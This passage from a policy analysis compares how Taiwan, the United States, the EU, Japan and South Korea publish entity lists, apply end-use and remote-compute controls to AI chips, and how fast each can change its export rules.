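News reports also differed on what the rule covered. Focus Taiwan and Business Recorder reported that exporters needed approval for any product, while MLex summarised the requirement as applying to controlled items. A maker of ordinary phone lenses would need a permit only under the first reading. That reading is probably right, but the agency could have made this clear by adding "including goods on no technology list" to its statement.

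Under the guidance on the official data page, exporters should also check the list when a foreign customer pays them and when they service a customer's products, and suspend the transaction if they find a match and have no licence. But the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) contain no rule about receiving payments. An exporter who had already shipped goods to Huawei and was waiting for the money would have needed advice from the agency.

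The press did not agree on the date either. AP's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to export control list* (2025) gave Sunday as the date of the last update. A company that shipped lenses to Huawei without a permit on Thursday 12 June would have broken the rule by the agency's date but not by AP's. A date beside each name on the list would have prevented the confusion.

The gap may have done no harm. For *Taiwan's Huawei ban lands*, Shu and Li asked suppliers of optical parts about the listing. Genius Electronic Optical confirmed that it supplied Huawei, but said the volumes were small and it made all its phone lens modules in China, outside the scope of the rule. Its larger rival Largan, which used to supply Huawei, would not discuss individual customers. Companies with less experience of export controls had more to lose from a late announcement, but reporters are less likely to have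 called them.

Taiwan has since improved its notices. After the June 2025 update, it promised exporters briefings on the rules, Export Compliance Daily reported. 國際貿易署 updated the list again on 9 June 2026 and issued a press release that afternoon, with a link to the complete list and a separate list of the changes. The release still gave only general grounds for the additions and none for the removals.

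Exporters had to rely on newspapers for information about individual listings. 林 explained that the year before, the United States had sanctioned two of the newly listed entities, a North Korean computer company and a North Korean bank. The American grounds included laundering the proceeds of cybercrime. Taiwan may have listed them on the same grounds, but the agency did not say so.

American notices are fuller. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on overseas data centres, went online before its formal publication. It opens with the reasons for the rule, then gives the effective date and a deadline for comments 60 days later. Under American law, filing a document with the Federal Register generally counts as notice to everyone it affects, whether or not they read it.

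Exporters get little warning of additions to the Entity List, which usually apply from the day of publication, but BIS normally lets goods already in transit continue for a limited time. Taiwan could do the same by including an effective date and a rule on goods in transit in each notice.

### Arguments for publishing and for discretion

The first reason to publish the list is fairness, since a company can't obey a rule it can't discover. Publication also saves work. If officials kept the names to themselves, every exporter with a doubtful customer would have to ask, and officials would have to answer thousands of questions about companies they had no interest in.

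Publishing the list also makes the controls harder to evade. Companies that the ministry recognises for their internal checks must report each suspicious order they refuse. If officials learn from such a report that a buyer in Shenzhen is a front for a weapons programme and tell nobody, the buyer can place the same order with another supplier. A public entry warns every supplier, and it may also deter banks and foreign suppliers whom Taiwanese law does not bind.

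Publication also helps prosecutors and inspectors, because an exporter can't easily plead ignorance of a name on a public list. According to Focus Taiwan's account of the DSET study, the government has no basis for acting under its end-user rules if a buyer is missing from the list. The study could compare Taiwan's list with that of the United States only because both are published, and journalists can make the same comparison. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that BIS listed Phytium, a Chinese supercomputing company linked to weapons programmes, only after the Washington Post had written about it.

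Taiwan has a particular interest in other governments publishing their entity lists, because its officials could not copy names from secret ones. It belongs to none of the multilateral regimes, whose members can share information about suspicious buyers in confidence. *Taiwan's Export Control System* (2017) called the system strong and modern but warned that the island's isolation continued to make it a target for illicit trade.

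Officials who prefer to keep listings secret worry most about warning the target. A company that expects to be listed can stock up beforehand, and one that sees its name on a list can set up a new company under another name. The risk of stockpiling is a good reason not to announce a listing in advance, but it doesn't justify secrecy afterwards, because the company will discover the restriction anyway when its suppliers start refusing orders. Name changes are a more serious problem, but publication helps if the entry includes addresses and directors' names, which a front company may forget to change.

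Publishing the reasons for a listing can expose intelligence. If officials learned of a diversion from an informant in the buyer's warehouse, a detailed explanation could identify that person. Officials can usually publish a vaguer reason, such as "supplied a military research institute", although a company that deals with only one such institute may still guess how they found out.

Fear of retaliation is a weaker reason to list companies without an announcement. Taiwan posted the Huawei listing that way, and China still responded with a blacklist of its own, WorldECR reported. Reporters found the names within a few days, and Chinese officials can download the file like anyone else. The lack of an announcement hid little from Beijing and left exporters uninformed.

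No published study has measured how much transparency affects compliance, evasion or the cost of screening. Taiwanese officials might be able to test this by using customs records to compare shipments to newly listed buyers after the unannounced update of June 2025 with those after the announced update of June 2026. The buyers differed greatly between the two updates, so the result would be rough, but it would be better than guessing.

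### Letters to individual exporters

A government can also restrict a buyer without publishing anything, by telling one exporter in writing that a particular sale needs a licence. American lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Japanese law and the EU's dual-use regulation give officials a similar power. Taiwan's regulations suggest that its officials may have one too. Article 15's special terms for some exports to the United States and Japan apply only if the buyer is neither on the entity list nor "named specifically" by the authorities. The regulations do not specify how officials name a buyer this way or whom they tell.

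A letter is quick to write and can be very precise. In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before publishing general rules on such chips. Nvidia disclosed the letter within days because it had to inform its investors. A privately held company might have kept it secret for much longer.

A letter binds only the company that receives it. In September 2020 BIS wrote to some of SMIC's American suppliers to require licences for certain products. A competitor without a letter could, in principle, go on selling similar products to SMIC until BIS publicly listed SMIC that December. The supplier that complied would lose the order, and SMIC would still get its equipment. Officials can write to every supplier they know of, but they are unlikely to know every supplier of ordinary components.

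A letter is excellent evidence in court that its recipient knew about the requirement, better than a public list with 11,000 names, but it does not show that anyone else knew. Judges also have no published text to interpret, so a dispute over one letter gives other exporters little guidance, especially if the government asks to keep the letter confidential. Letters are most defensible as a stopgap for a few weeks while officials prepare a public entry. After that, it is harder to justify restricting the recipient but not its competitors.

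### Getting off the list

The United States has the most developed procedure of the three. Its regulations allow a company to be listed if there is reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts", to believe that it is acting, or is likely to act, against American security or foreign policy interests. A committee from several departments adds names by majority vote. A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove it, but removal needs a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if the others vote to remove it.

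Published reasons can help a company get off the list by showing it what to change. BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for mass web monitoring and censorship. Sandvine knew what the objection was, so it changed its business and began to leave countries with poor human rights records. BIS removed it that October.

The courts offer listed companies less recourse, because Congress has exempted American export controls from the law under which judges normally review whether an agency's decision was reasonable. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS listed in 2020 over forced labour in Xinjiang, argued that the export control statute did not cover human rights. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing, because the company had not shown that officials had clearly exceeded their powers.

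Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, had more success challenging a different list. In January 2021 the US Defense Department named it as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department's evidence included an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. Courts could review that decision under ordinary law, and in March a judge found the evidence inadequate and blocked the ban. The department dropped the designation two months later. Both companies knew why they had been listed, so the different outcomes probably had more to do with what the judges were allowed to review.

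In Europe, governments have lost sanctions cases because they kept their reasons secret. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled financial sanctions on Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The EU then gave him a summary of reasons and listed him again. In 2013 the court ruled against the EU again, finding one of the reasons too vague and the others unsupported by evidence. Publishing reasons therefore makes a weak listing easier to challenge, but in a system with full judicial review, a court can annul even a well-founded listing if the government withholds its reasons.

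Taiwan's export regulations contain no criteria for listing, no way to request removal and no special appeal. Officials do remove names, including seven in September 2025, but they have published no test for removal. It is also unclear whether a Taiwanese court would hear a foreign company's complaint about the list, because the exporter, not the listed company, needs the permit.

The exporter has more recourse than the listed company. If officials refuse a permit, the exporter can bring an administrative appeal and then go to court under Taiwan's general law. That law normally requires officials to give reasons for a written decision, but it exempts acts concerning national security from its procedural rules. Japan's list is similarly mainly a guide for exporters, so the natural decision to challenge is the refusal of a licence. A listed company has very little to challenge in court if it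 loses customers because they are too nervous to apply.

Taiwan will have to decide again whether to give reasons if it reviews the old American listings that it never adopted. If it added Fujian Jinhua without giving a reason, the chipmaker could point to its acquittal in the American trade secrets case. If officials cited reports of a link with Huawei as their concern, the acquittal would be irrelevant, but they would have to be confident that the reports were true.

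## End-use controls: licensing goods by what they will be used for

Suppose a university in Kuala Lumpur orders an AI server from a Taiwanese company. Its doctors might use the server to train a program that reads chest scans, its engineers to simulate the airflow around a missile, or its linguists to train a chatbot. The end user (the university) and the destination (Malaysia) are the same in each case, but the end use, meaning the work the server does, is different.

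A technology list or an entity list would treat the three sales alike. Under an end-use control, the company needs a licence to sell the server for missile work, even if the server is on no technology list. It does not need one to sell the server for chest scans or, in most countries, for the chatbot.

This precision is the main attraction of end-use controls. They are difficult to apply because the server leaves Taiwan before the university uses it. The university may not have decided what to use it for yet, and could do all three kinds of work on it in the same week.

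### What the exporter has to know

Exporters can't be certain how their goods will be used, so a catch-all control has to specify how much they must know before they need a licence. The usual triggers are that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, has reason to suspect one, or has been told of one by the government. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence once officials inform it that its goods are or may be meant for a prohibited use. If the exporter learns of such a use by itself, it must tell the officials, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also require one when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" such a use, so companies in different member states can have different duties even if they have the same suspicion.

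American rules rely on "knowledge", which they define to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge from a person's "conscious disregard" of the facts, so a salesperson who avoids asking an obvious question takes a risk. South Korea's Foreign Trade Act goes further and lists the circumstances that count as suspicious. They include a buyer who avoids saying what the goods are for, goods that don't fit the buyer's business, a buyer who refuses installation or training, and a freight company as the final recipient.

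Suppose the university asks the Taiwanese company whether the server can run software for hypersonic airflow. The company now has reason to suspect missile work, but it probably doesn't know, because some civilian scientists also study hypersonic flow. If the law requires a licence only when the government has informed the exporter, the sale can go ahead unless officials happen to hear of it.

A suspicion trigger catches more dangerous sales than the others, but it encourages cautious companies to turn down honest customers or refer every doubtful order to officials. A government notice gives the exporter certainty, but it requires good intelligence about the sale, and officials may not learn of the sale until the goods reach customs. Most governments sensibly use more than one trigger.

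### Statements, warning signs and inspections

Exporters usually begin by asking for an end-user statement, a signed document in which the buyer says what the goods are for and where they will be, and promises not to divert them. Although smugglers will readily sign one, the statement is useful because it makes honest buyers check their plans and because prosecutors can later use a false one as evidence.

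The United States asks for much more before it licenses chips like the H200 for China. Under its January 2026 rule, the chips must be for non-military uses, and the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants must also list any remote users who are based in China, Russia or several other countries, or whose parent company is, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory can confirm what the chips can do, but officials depend on the recipient for nearly all information about how they are used.

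Governments also publish warning signs to help exporters judge these answers. In December 2024 BIS added eight to its guidance, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. One is when a factory that isn't supposed to make advanced chips orders equipment designed for them. A warning sign does not prove a prohibited use, but an exporter who sees one has to resolve the doubt before shipping.

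After delivery, officials or the seller's staff can visit the buyer to check how it is using the goods. American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to make these visits in China. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, it can add a buyer to the Unverified List if the buyer's government blocks a check for 60 days, and can begin moving the buyer to the Entity List after another 60 days.

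A cheaper way to find out whether a chip has moved is to time its reply to a signal from a computer in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out Hong Kong. *Export Controls*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that this method is more cost-effective than physical inspection and would probably work best combined with a small number of inspections. It would have been useful against the diversion alleged in the Keelung case. But it could not show whether the university's server was reading chest scans or simulating a missile, because the server would answer from the same place either way.

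### Two kinds of end-use list

The term "end-use list" can mean a list of prohibited uses, such as developing, making or storing chemical weapons, which names no particular goods. It can also mean a list of ordinary goods that need a licence when a prohibited use is likely. An exporter who confuses the two may think its pump needs no licence because it isn't on the list of goods, but a catch-all control still applies if the exporter knows the pump is for a nerve gas factory.

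South Korea has the longer experience with lists of goods. Its exporters need a "situational licence" for certain items outside the main technology list that a buyer might divert to weapons. The government added 682 items for Russia and Belarus on 24 February 2024, including heavy construction machinery, batteries, machine tools and aircraft components, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025). It added another 243 that September, including metal-cutting machines and sensors. The total has risen from 57 in 2022 to 1,402, according to the law firm Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026).

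Yoon & Yang describe situational licences as a control on goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them. Russia is unlikely to want South Korean excavators for its nuclear programme, and Chambers gives a high risk of military use as the reason for the September additions. The government has in effect decided that a dangerous use is likely whenever these goods go to Russia. Small exporters therefore do not have to guess what a Russian builder will do with an excavator, and customs officers can check the shipment against a code.

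The disadvantage is that harmless sales need a licence too. South Korea later let exporters send certain medical devices, such as diagnostic X-ray machines, to Russia without a situational licence if they supplied the right documents. Taiwan's list for Russia and Belarus has the same advantages and much the same disadvantage. Both lists are closer to technology lists for two countries than to end-use controls.

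Taiwan could write a similar list of AI servers for China, and its current plan may lead to something like one. But mistakenly restricting sales to harmless buyers would do more damage, because Taiwan's electronics companies do far more business with China than they ever did with Russia.

### Why controls on weapons fit AI chips poorly

Catch-all controls work best for goods like pumps and valves, which a weapons programme needs in particular sizes and materials. If a missile institute orders a valve that resists rocket fuel, the exporter has a good idea of what it is for. An AI chip has far more uses, and its connection with a weapon is usually much less direct. A company may use one to train a customer service model that an army later adapts to plan attacks.

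In the United States, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) argues in broad terms that large AI models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and autonomous weapons. This may justify controlling all advanced chips, but it doesn't help an exporter judge one sale, because it applies equally to every customer with a large model. Exporters would need a licence for every such sale if they treated the argument as grounds for suspicion, and for almost none if they ignored it.

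The United States avoided this problem in October 2022 by naming two uses that are easier to recognise than a weapons programme. These were supercomputers and chip manufacturing, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The rules define a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion calculations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within about 1,180 cubic metres. Around 1,500 of Nvidia's H100s would be enough. A supplier can estimate from the size of an order whether the system would meet this definition, without finding out what the customer will calculate.

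For manufacturing, the original rule covered factories making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. Allen and Goldston note that BIS changed this definition in December 2024 and again the next month. If an exporter knows that a Chinese factory makes chips this advanced, it needs a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, even an ordinary one. If it doesn't know how advanced the factory is, it still needs a licence for listed chipmaking equipment and materials. The exporter therefore can't avoid the licence requirement for the most important goods by not asking.

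| | Weapons uses covered | Other uses covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons of mass destruction; military uses in certain countries | Supercomputers and advanced chip production in China; some data centres with Chinese customers |
| European Union | Weapons of mass destruction; military uses in countries under an arms embargo | Surveillance equipment for repression or serious human rights abuses |
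| Japan | Weapons of mass destruction; conventional weapons | None |
| South Korea | Weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems | None, apart from the broad list for Russia and Belarus |
| Taiwan | Weapons of mass destruction | None |

The European rule on surveillance equipment shows that a catch-all control can cover uses other than weapons. But it applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance, so an ordinary AI chip would fall outside it even if the police were buying it.

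The United States also has a rule on AI chips that depends on the buyer rather than the use. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced computing items to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. To apply the rule, an exporter only has to find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

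### Japan's reform of October 2025

Japan has extended its catch-all control but still ties it to weapons. Before October 2025, a Japanese company selling unlisted goods to most countries needed a licence on conventional weapons grounds only if the trade ministry, METI, had told it to apply. METI wanted to change this because of the growing risk that buyers would divert general-purpose technology to military use.

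The new rules came into force on 9 October 2025. They divide unlisted goods into two groups by risk. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) lists certain semiconductors in the riskier group, and Baker McKenzie's *Updates Regarding Export Controls and Sanctions Against the Russian Federation* gives machine tools, integrated circuits and drone parts as examples. Exporters of these goods now have to judge the danger themselves, while exporters of less risky goods can generally still wait to hear from the ministry.

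The ministry can now also require a licence for sales to friendly countries, according to the trade portal India Business & Trade. This matters for diversion because a smuggler would prefer to buy through a country that Japan trusts. To help exporters with their new duty, METI (2025) added organisations linked to conventional weapons to its published End User List, which had covered only those linked to weapons of mass destruction and missiles.

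Under the reform, a Japanese supplier of small AI chips to a Chinese drone maker may now have to apply for a licence even if the government has not warned it. The reform changes nothing if the customer is training a chatbot. It probably brings Japan's policy closer to America's on drones than on AI.

### Renting computing power to a Chinese company

A Chinese company that can't import AI chips can rent chips that stay in another country, sending its work over the internet and receiving only the results. American rules allowed this for years. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

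The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this freedom. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its advanced chips or servers will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other places. That is about 760 H100s at the scores calculated earlier. BIS will review applications case by case. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to linked data centres together as well as to single ones, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a network across several buildings.

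The operator also needs a licence if it takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived. If it was already renting out that much computing power before the rule, it must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or risk losing access to further exports. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, are exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security believes they don't pose the same threat to national security.

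Suppose a Taiwanese company sells 2,000 of these chips, in servers, to a data centre in Malaysia. The company can find out who owns the data centre and ask about the main tenants. If the operator used a contract with a Chinese AI company to get a loan, the seller may well see that contract. But it can't know who will rent the servers two years later.

The operator is in a much better position, because it has the contracts and payment records and can measure how much power each customer uses. A Chinese company can still deceive it by renting through a local reseller. Even an honest operator will find the recommender exception difficult to apply, because a social media company can train a recommender system and a language model on the same chips. The operator might notice differences in how the two jobs use memory and networks, but it normally has no right to read its customer's code. This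 exception is the only part of the rule that depends on what the computing is for, since the rest depends on who the customer is and how much it rents.

Officials can check contracts and capacity if they have access to the operator's records. A government with influence over the operator can insist on access, and American officials can threaten to block its next shipment. Taiwan could make a similar threat if it put AI servers on its technology list and attached conditions to each permit. Without an equivalent of the FDPR, though, it would have trouble penalising a Malaysian company that later broke those conditions. The operator could also buy servers that Taiwanese companies assemble outside Taiwan.

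A limit on capacity also doesn't account for how long a customer uses the hardware. A company could rent 700 H100s for a year and stay below the threshold, while another would exceed it by renting 800 for a week. Kim proposes in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* that South Korea and the United States count the computing a customer uses over a period. Kim compares a group that runs 100 H100s for two days with one that runs them almost daily for six months. The second group gets roughly 90 times as much computing from the same hardware.

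Counting usage would better measure what a customer can train, but it would require operators to report continuously, and customers could divide their work among unconnected companies. Kim accepts that data and skilled staff matter as well as computing. South Korean law is some way from such a system. It controls the act of providing technology, and Kim finds it unclear whether letting someone use a processor remotely counts as providing it.

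The American legal basis is not entirely settled either. BIS regulates rental through the export and transfer of chips, and Morrison Foerster call some of its claims about earlier data centre deals contestable. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access itself, and sent it to the Senate, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. A government writing a new statute could avoid this uncertainty by stating whether renting a controlled computer to a foreigner requires a licence.

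### Bitmain's engineers in Taiwan

Bitmain, the Chinese maker of bitcoin-mining machines, recruited experienced engineers in Taiwan to design AI chips and let them stay there. Min-yen Chiang of the think tank DSET calls this "remote poaching" in a study of the company. The Diplomat's *Unveiling the Remote-Poaching Model* (2024) reports that Taiwanese teams designed the chips, managed their production at TSMC and oversaw packaging and testing.

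IC Link, a company connected with Bitmain, hired 200 engineers in 2018 from Taiwanese chip designers such as MediaTek, offering about double the usual pay. Prosecutors said the recruiters advertised openly on Taiwanese job sites, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

Taiwan screens both incoming and outgoing investment, but the arrangement escaped both reviews. Most of the money for the chips stayed in China with Beijing Jingshi, which Bitmain had spun off in 2019, so there was little incoming investment to review. The Taiwanese engineers held their shares in Beijing Jingshi through a Hong Kong company with the minimum possible capital, far below Taiwan's threshold for reviewing outgoing investment.

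An end-use control would also have had trouble with this case. The engineers presumably knew what the chip could do, and many must have known that a Chinese company was paying for it. They had less reason to know who would buy it. Some of the products went into surveillance systems for Chinese "smart cities", which would be a good reason for concern but is unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. If an engineer sent design files to Beijing, officials could treat that as an export of technology, but they would first have to find the files and show that the technology was on a control list or that its use was prohibited.

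Taiwanese investigators used a simpler rule. Chinese companies need government approval to operate in Taiwan, and most of the design companies that investigators raided did not have it. Officials could show this from job advertisements, salaries and office leases, without proving what anyone would do with a chip. The Diplomat reports that the raids stopped Bitmain's recruitment and that the authorities uncovered dozens of similar cases in about three years.

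This approach works well for an office with 200 engineers, but it would be less useful against one engineer who works from home for a Singapore company with a hidden Chinese owner. A control on services could cover that case, just as an American rule restricts American citizens from helping Chinese chip factories, but officials would still have to discover the work.

Regulators can also check end use at the chip factory, since a designer eventually has to send it a design. BIS's 2025 rule requires factories to vet new design customers and report more on the riskier ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that Chinese companies had been hiding behind shell companies and intermediary designers. For example, chips from Sophgo, an offshoot of Bitmain, ended up with Huawei.

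Chiang argues that stopping the remote poaching of engineers slows China's AI industry because they pass on skills as well as products. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. The raids dealt with who designed the chips in Taiwan and left most of the purchases alone. Bitmain could still buy from TSMC, and was allegedly a major source of demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre chips in the second quarter of 2024.

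### A cluster with civilian and military users

Suppose a Chinese regional computing centre orders enough processors for a large cluster. Its customers include weather forecasters, a car company and a naval research institute. In its end-user statement, the centre accurately gives the purpose as "scientific research".

With some effort, the exporter can learn more about who uses a computing centre. Scientists often thank the centre in their published papers, so a search may turn up authors from military institutes. The exporter could also ask for a list of customers. But it can't easily tell what the users are working on, because a professor at a civilian university may have a naval contract, and software that models airflow around a car can also have military uses.

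An end-use control has to define how much military work triggers it. The EU's catch-all applies if the goods are meant for a prohibited use "in their entirety or in part". On a strict reading, it covers a centre that spends one hour in a hundred on military work, provided the exporter knows about the work and the rule prohibits it. A looser test, such as the cluster's main use, would let the naval institute rent time on a machine it could not buy.

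Officials could license the cluster on condition that the centre excludes military customers and keeps a record of every job. The records would show which account ran a job, for how long and on how many processors, but officials would be relying on the centre to record its own violations. Inspectors could compare the records with electricity use and interview the staff if the host government let them in, which they could not count on in China.

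The American supercomputer rule deals with this case by requiring a licence for any cluster above a certain size, whoever its customers are. This burdens the weather forecasters and does not cover smaller clusters. A government in Taipei or Seoul might reasonably base its decision on where the cluster is. It could accept a Norwegian computing centre's promise to exclude military customers, because the authorities there would help to check it, and refuse the same promise from a centre in Chengdu.

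## Changing the rules quickly

In November 2022, Nvidia began offering its A800 chip to Chinese customers, a month after the United States published the limits that the chip was designed to avoid. The US rule that covered the chip took effect on 17 November 2023. A government's capacity to adjust its export controls can be measured by the time it takes to go from noticing a problem like this to having a rule that binds exporters, which in this case was about a year.

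The delay has four stages. Officials first have to detect the problem, and ministers then decide what to do about it. The government next follows the legal procedure to draft the rule, consult on it and publish it. The published rule often takes effect only after a further wait.

BIS learned of the A800 almost immediately, because Nvidia announced the chip. The new rule took effect 31 days after its release on 17 October 2023, so BIS spent most of the year deciding and drafting. On 23 October, it told Nvidia to apply the new requirements at once to its most powerful data-centre products, which shortened the wait for the chips BIS cared about most.

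A faster legal procedure does not help a government when the delay is at another stage. Taiwan's plan to control AI chips became public in June 2026, but several ministries were still discussing it in December. In the Sophgo case, the delay was in detection, because Huawei already had the chips before an outside research firm took apart Huawei's processor.

### Legal ways to save time

The simplest way to make export controls quick to change is to keep the control list out of the statute. Parliament gives a minister the power to require licences, and the minister lists the goods in an order that officials can amend without a new vote. The Dutch controls on chipmaking machines are in a ministerial regulation, and South Korea's lists are annexes to a notice from its trade ministry.

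Japan's dispute with South Korea shows how much the type of legal instrument can affect the speed of a rule change. On 1 July 2019 the Japanese trade ministry announced two measures. It required individual licences for the chip chemicals by changing its own circular notices, and this took effect on 4 July. To remove South Korea from the list of trusted partners, the government had to amend a cabinet order after taking public comments, and that change took effect on 28 August.

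The government undid the two measures in the same order. METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023) changed the treatment of the three chemicals in March 2023. South Korea regained its trusted status on 21 July, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023). Politics may explain some of the gap between the two changes in 2023, but in 2019 the ministry wanted both changes at once and still had to wait eight weeks longer for the change to South Korea's status.

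The United States saves time by issuing interim final rules, which officials can enforce before the comment period ends and revise later. BIS used this method for its three main chip rules of 2022 and 2023, partly to prevent stockpiling, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress. BIS can do this easily because Congress has exempted export controls from the general law that requires agencies to take comments first.

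The first of those rules surprised exporters, but BIS had spent months preparing it. BIS received information from the National Security Council in January 2022 and began work that spring. It took technical advice from other departments and from a committee that includes industry representatives, and six other departments reviewed the draft. BIS released the rule on 7 October, and all of it was in force two weeks later. Most of the time was therefore spent before the announcement, when Chinese buyers could do less to respond.

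Governments can also use emergency powers. South Korea's Foreign Trade Act has long let the government restrict trade in a war or natural disaster, in response to unfair discrimination by another country, or to maintain international peace. An amendment of April 2026 added threats to national security and several other grounds, as 박지영 (2026) reports in *국가안보 위협에도 수출입 제한*. It took effect six months later, on 22 October. Its implementing decree sets out how officials must investigate, take expert advice and hear affected parties before they act. These steps should prevent some bad decisions, but they also slow the government down in an emergency.

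An emergency power can become routine. The main American export control statute lapsed in 2001. For most of the next 17 years, presidents kept the controls in force under an emergency powers law by declaring every year that the emergency continued. Congress gave the controls a permanent basis in 2018.

Fixed review and expiry dates also save time by forcing officials to make decisions they might otherwise put off. The suspension of the American ownership rule for listed companies, for example, ends on 10 January 2027 unless BIS extends it again. Exporters therefore know when to look for news, but buyers also know how long they have to place orders before the rule returns.

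### From announcement to entry into force

| Measure | Announced | Procedure | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: AI chips and chipmaking machines | 7 October 2022 | Comments after release | 7 to 21 October 2022 | 0 to 14 |
| Netherlands: chipmaking machines | 8 March 2023 | Regulation published in June | 1 September 2023 | 177 |
| Japan: 23 types of chipmaking machine | 31 March 2023 | Order issued on 23 May | 23 July 2023 | 114 |
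| United States: revised chip rules | 17 October 2023 | Comments after release | 17 November 2023 | 31 |
| South Korea: more goods for Russia and Belarus | 5 September 2024 | Ministerial notice | 9 September 2024 | 4 |
| Netherlands: older ASML machines | 6 September 2024 | Ministerial regulation | 7 September 2024 | 1 |
| Netherlands: measuring and inspection equipment | 15 January 2025 | Ministerial regulation | 1 April 2025 | 76 |
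| Taiwan: quantum computers and other items | 17 November 2025 | 60 days for comments | 11 February 2026 | 86 |
| South Korea: AI chips and chipmaking machines | 13 July 2026 | 30 days for comments | 1 September 2026 (planned) | 50 |

These figures leave out the time spent on detection and most of the time spent on the decision. The Japanese controls took effect about nine and a half months after the American rule of October 2022, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after it. South Korea's four days in 2024 are counted from the announcement of the final notice, so the real time would be longer if there was any earlier consultation.

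The Dutch government took 177 days to change its export rules in 2023 and one day in 2024, using the same legal powers. The second change was much easier because ASML already needed American licences for some shipments of the machines, so it knew what to expect, and buyers had less to gain from a rush. In 2023 the government also announced its policy more than three months before it published the regulation, whereas BIS had finished its text before telling anyone outside the process. Announcing the policy first gives buyers notice before exporters have a text to prepare for.

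The Dutch could add to their controls more quickly once they had a regulation to amend. The list grew from eight types of equipment in 2023 to 12 in September 2024 and 27 in April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*. The article attributes the April 2025 expansion to the American controls of December 2024, so the Dutch response took about four months.

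Taiwan took 86 days, 60 of them for comments, which was a reasonable pace for quantum computers because few Taiwanese companies export them. But BusinessWorld's *Taiwan to further tighten export controls for dual-use technology* noted that when the ministry opened the comment period, it did not say when the rules would take effect, so companies had time to plan but did not know what date to plan for.

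### South Korea's new powers

Until August 2024, South Korea's control list had to follow the multilateral regimes, so the trade ministry had no clear power to add an item that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar. The legislature then added the words "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation" to Article 19 of the Foreign Trade Act. Allen and Goldston think this may allow controls agreed among a smaller group of countries, such as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. According to Chambers, a July 2024 decree went further and gave the government a basis for acting independently of the regimes.

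The ministry could already move quickly in some areas. In April 2023 it used the same kind of notice to announce restrictions on exporting 741 items, including cars and steel, to Russia and Belarus, as Asia Business Daily reported. These restrictions relied on situational licences, which did not need agreement in a regime. The old wording mainly hindered permanent entries that apply to every destination, the kind South Korea would need for advanced chips.

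The ministry's first proposal after the change came in December 2024 and covered 21 items, including quantum computers, very low-temperature cooling systems and 3D printing. Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers* says that the ministry based the additions on discussions within the regimes, and that many countries had already adopted similar controls. In 2025 Chambers reported that South Korea had still made no independent designations.

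BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), a briefing from a Seoul law firm, shows that by the summer of 2026 South Korea's list already had entries for AI chips and chipmaking machines. In July the ministry proposed renumbering and widening them. It said the changes reflected both the regimes and comparable multilateral cooperation, which echoes the statute's new wording. Wassenaar has not agreed on an AI chip entry of this kind, so the ministry has almost certainly used the wider power. There is no similar sign that it has used the decree to control something on its own judgement before any partner did.

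The AI chip entry also shows how a government that copies another country's controls can fall behind. South Korea's existing entry covers a chip only if it has both a total processing performance of at least 6,000 and a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second, so it misses Nvidia's H800, which has a slower connection. The United States dropped the connection-speed test in October 2023, and South Korea proposed doing the same in July 2026.

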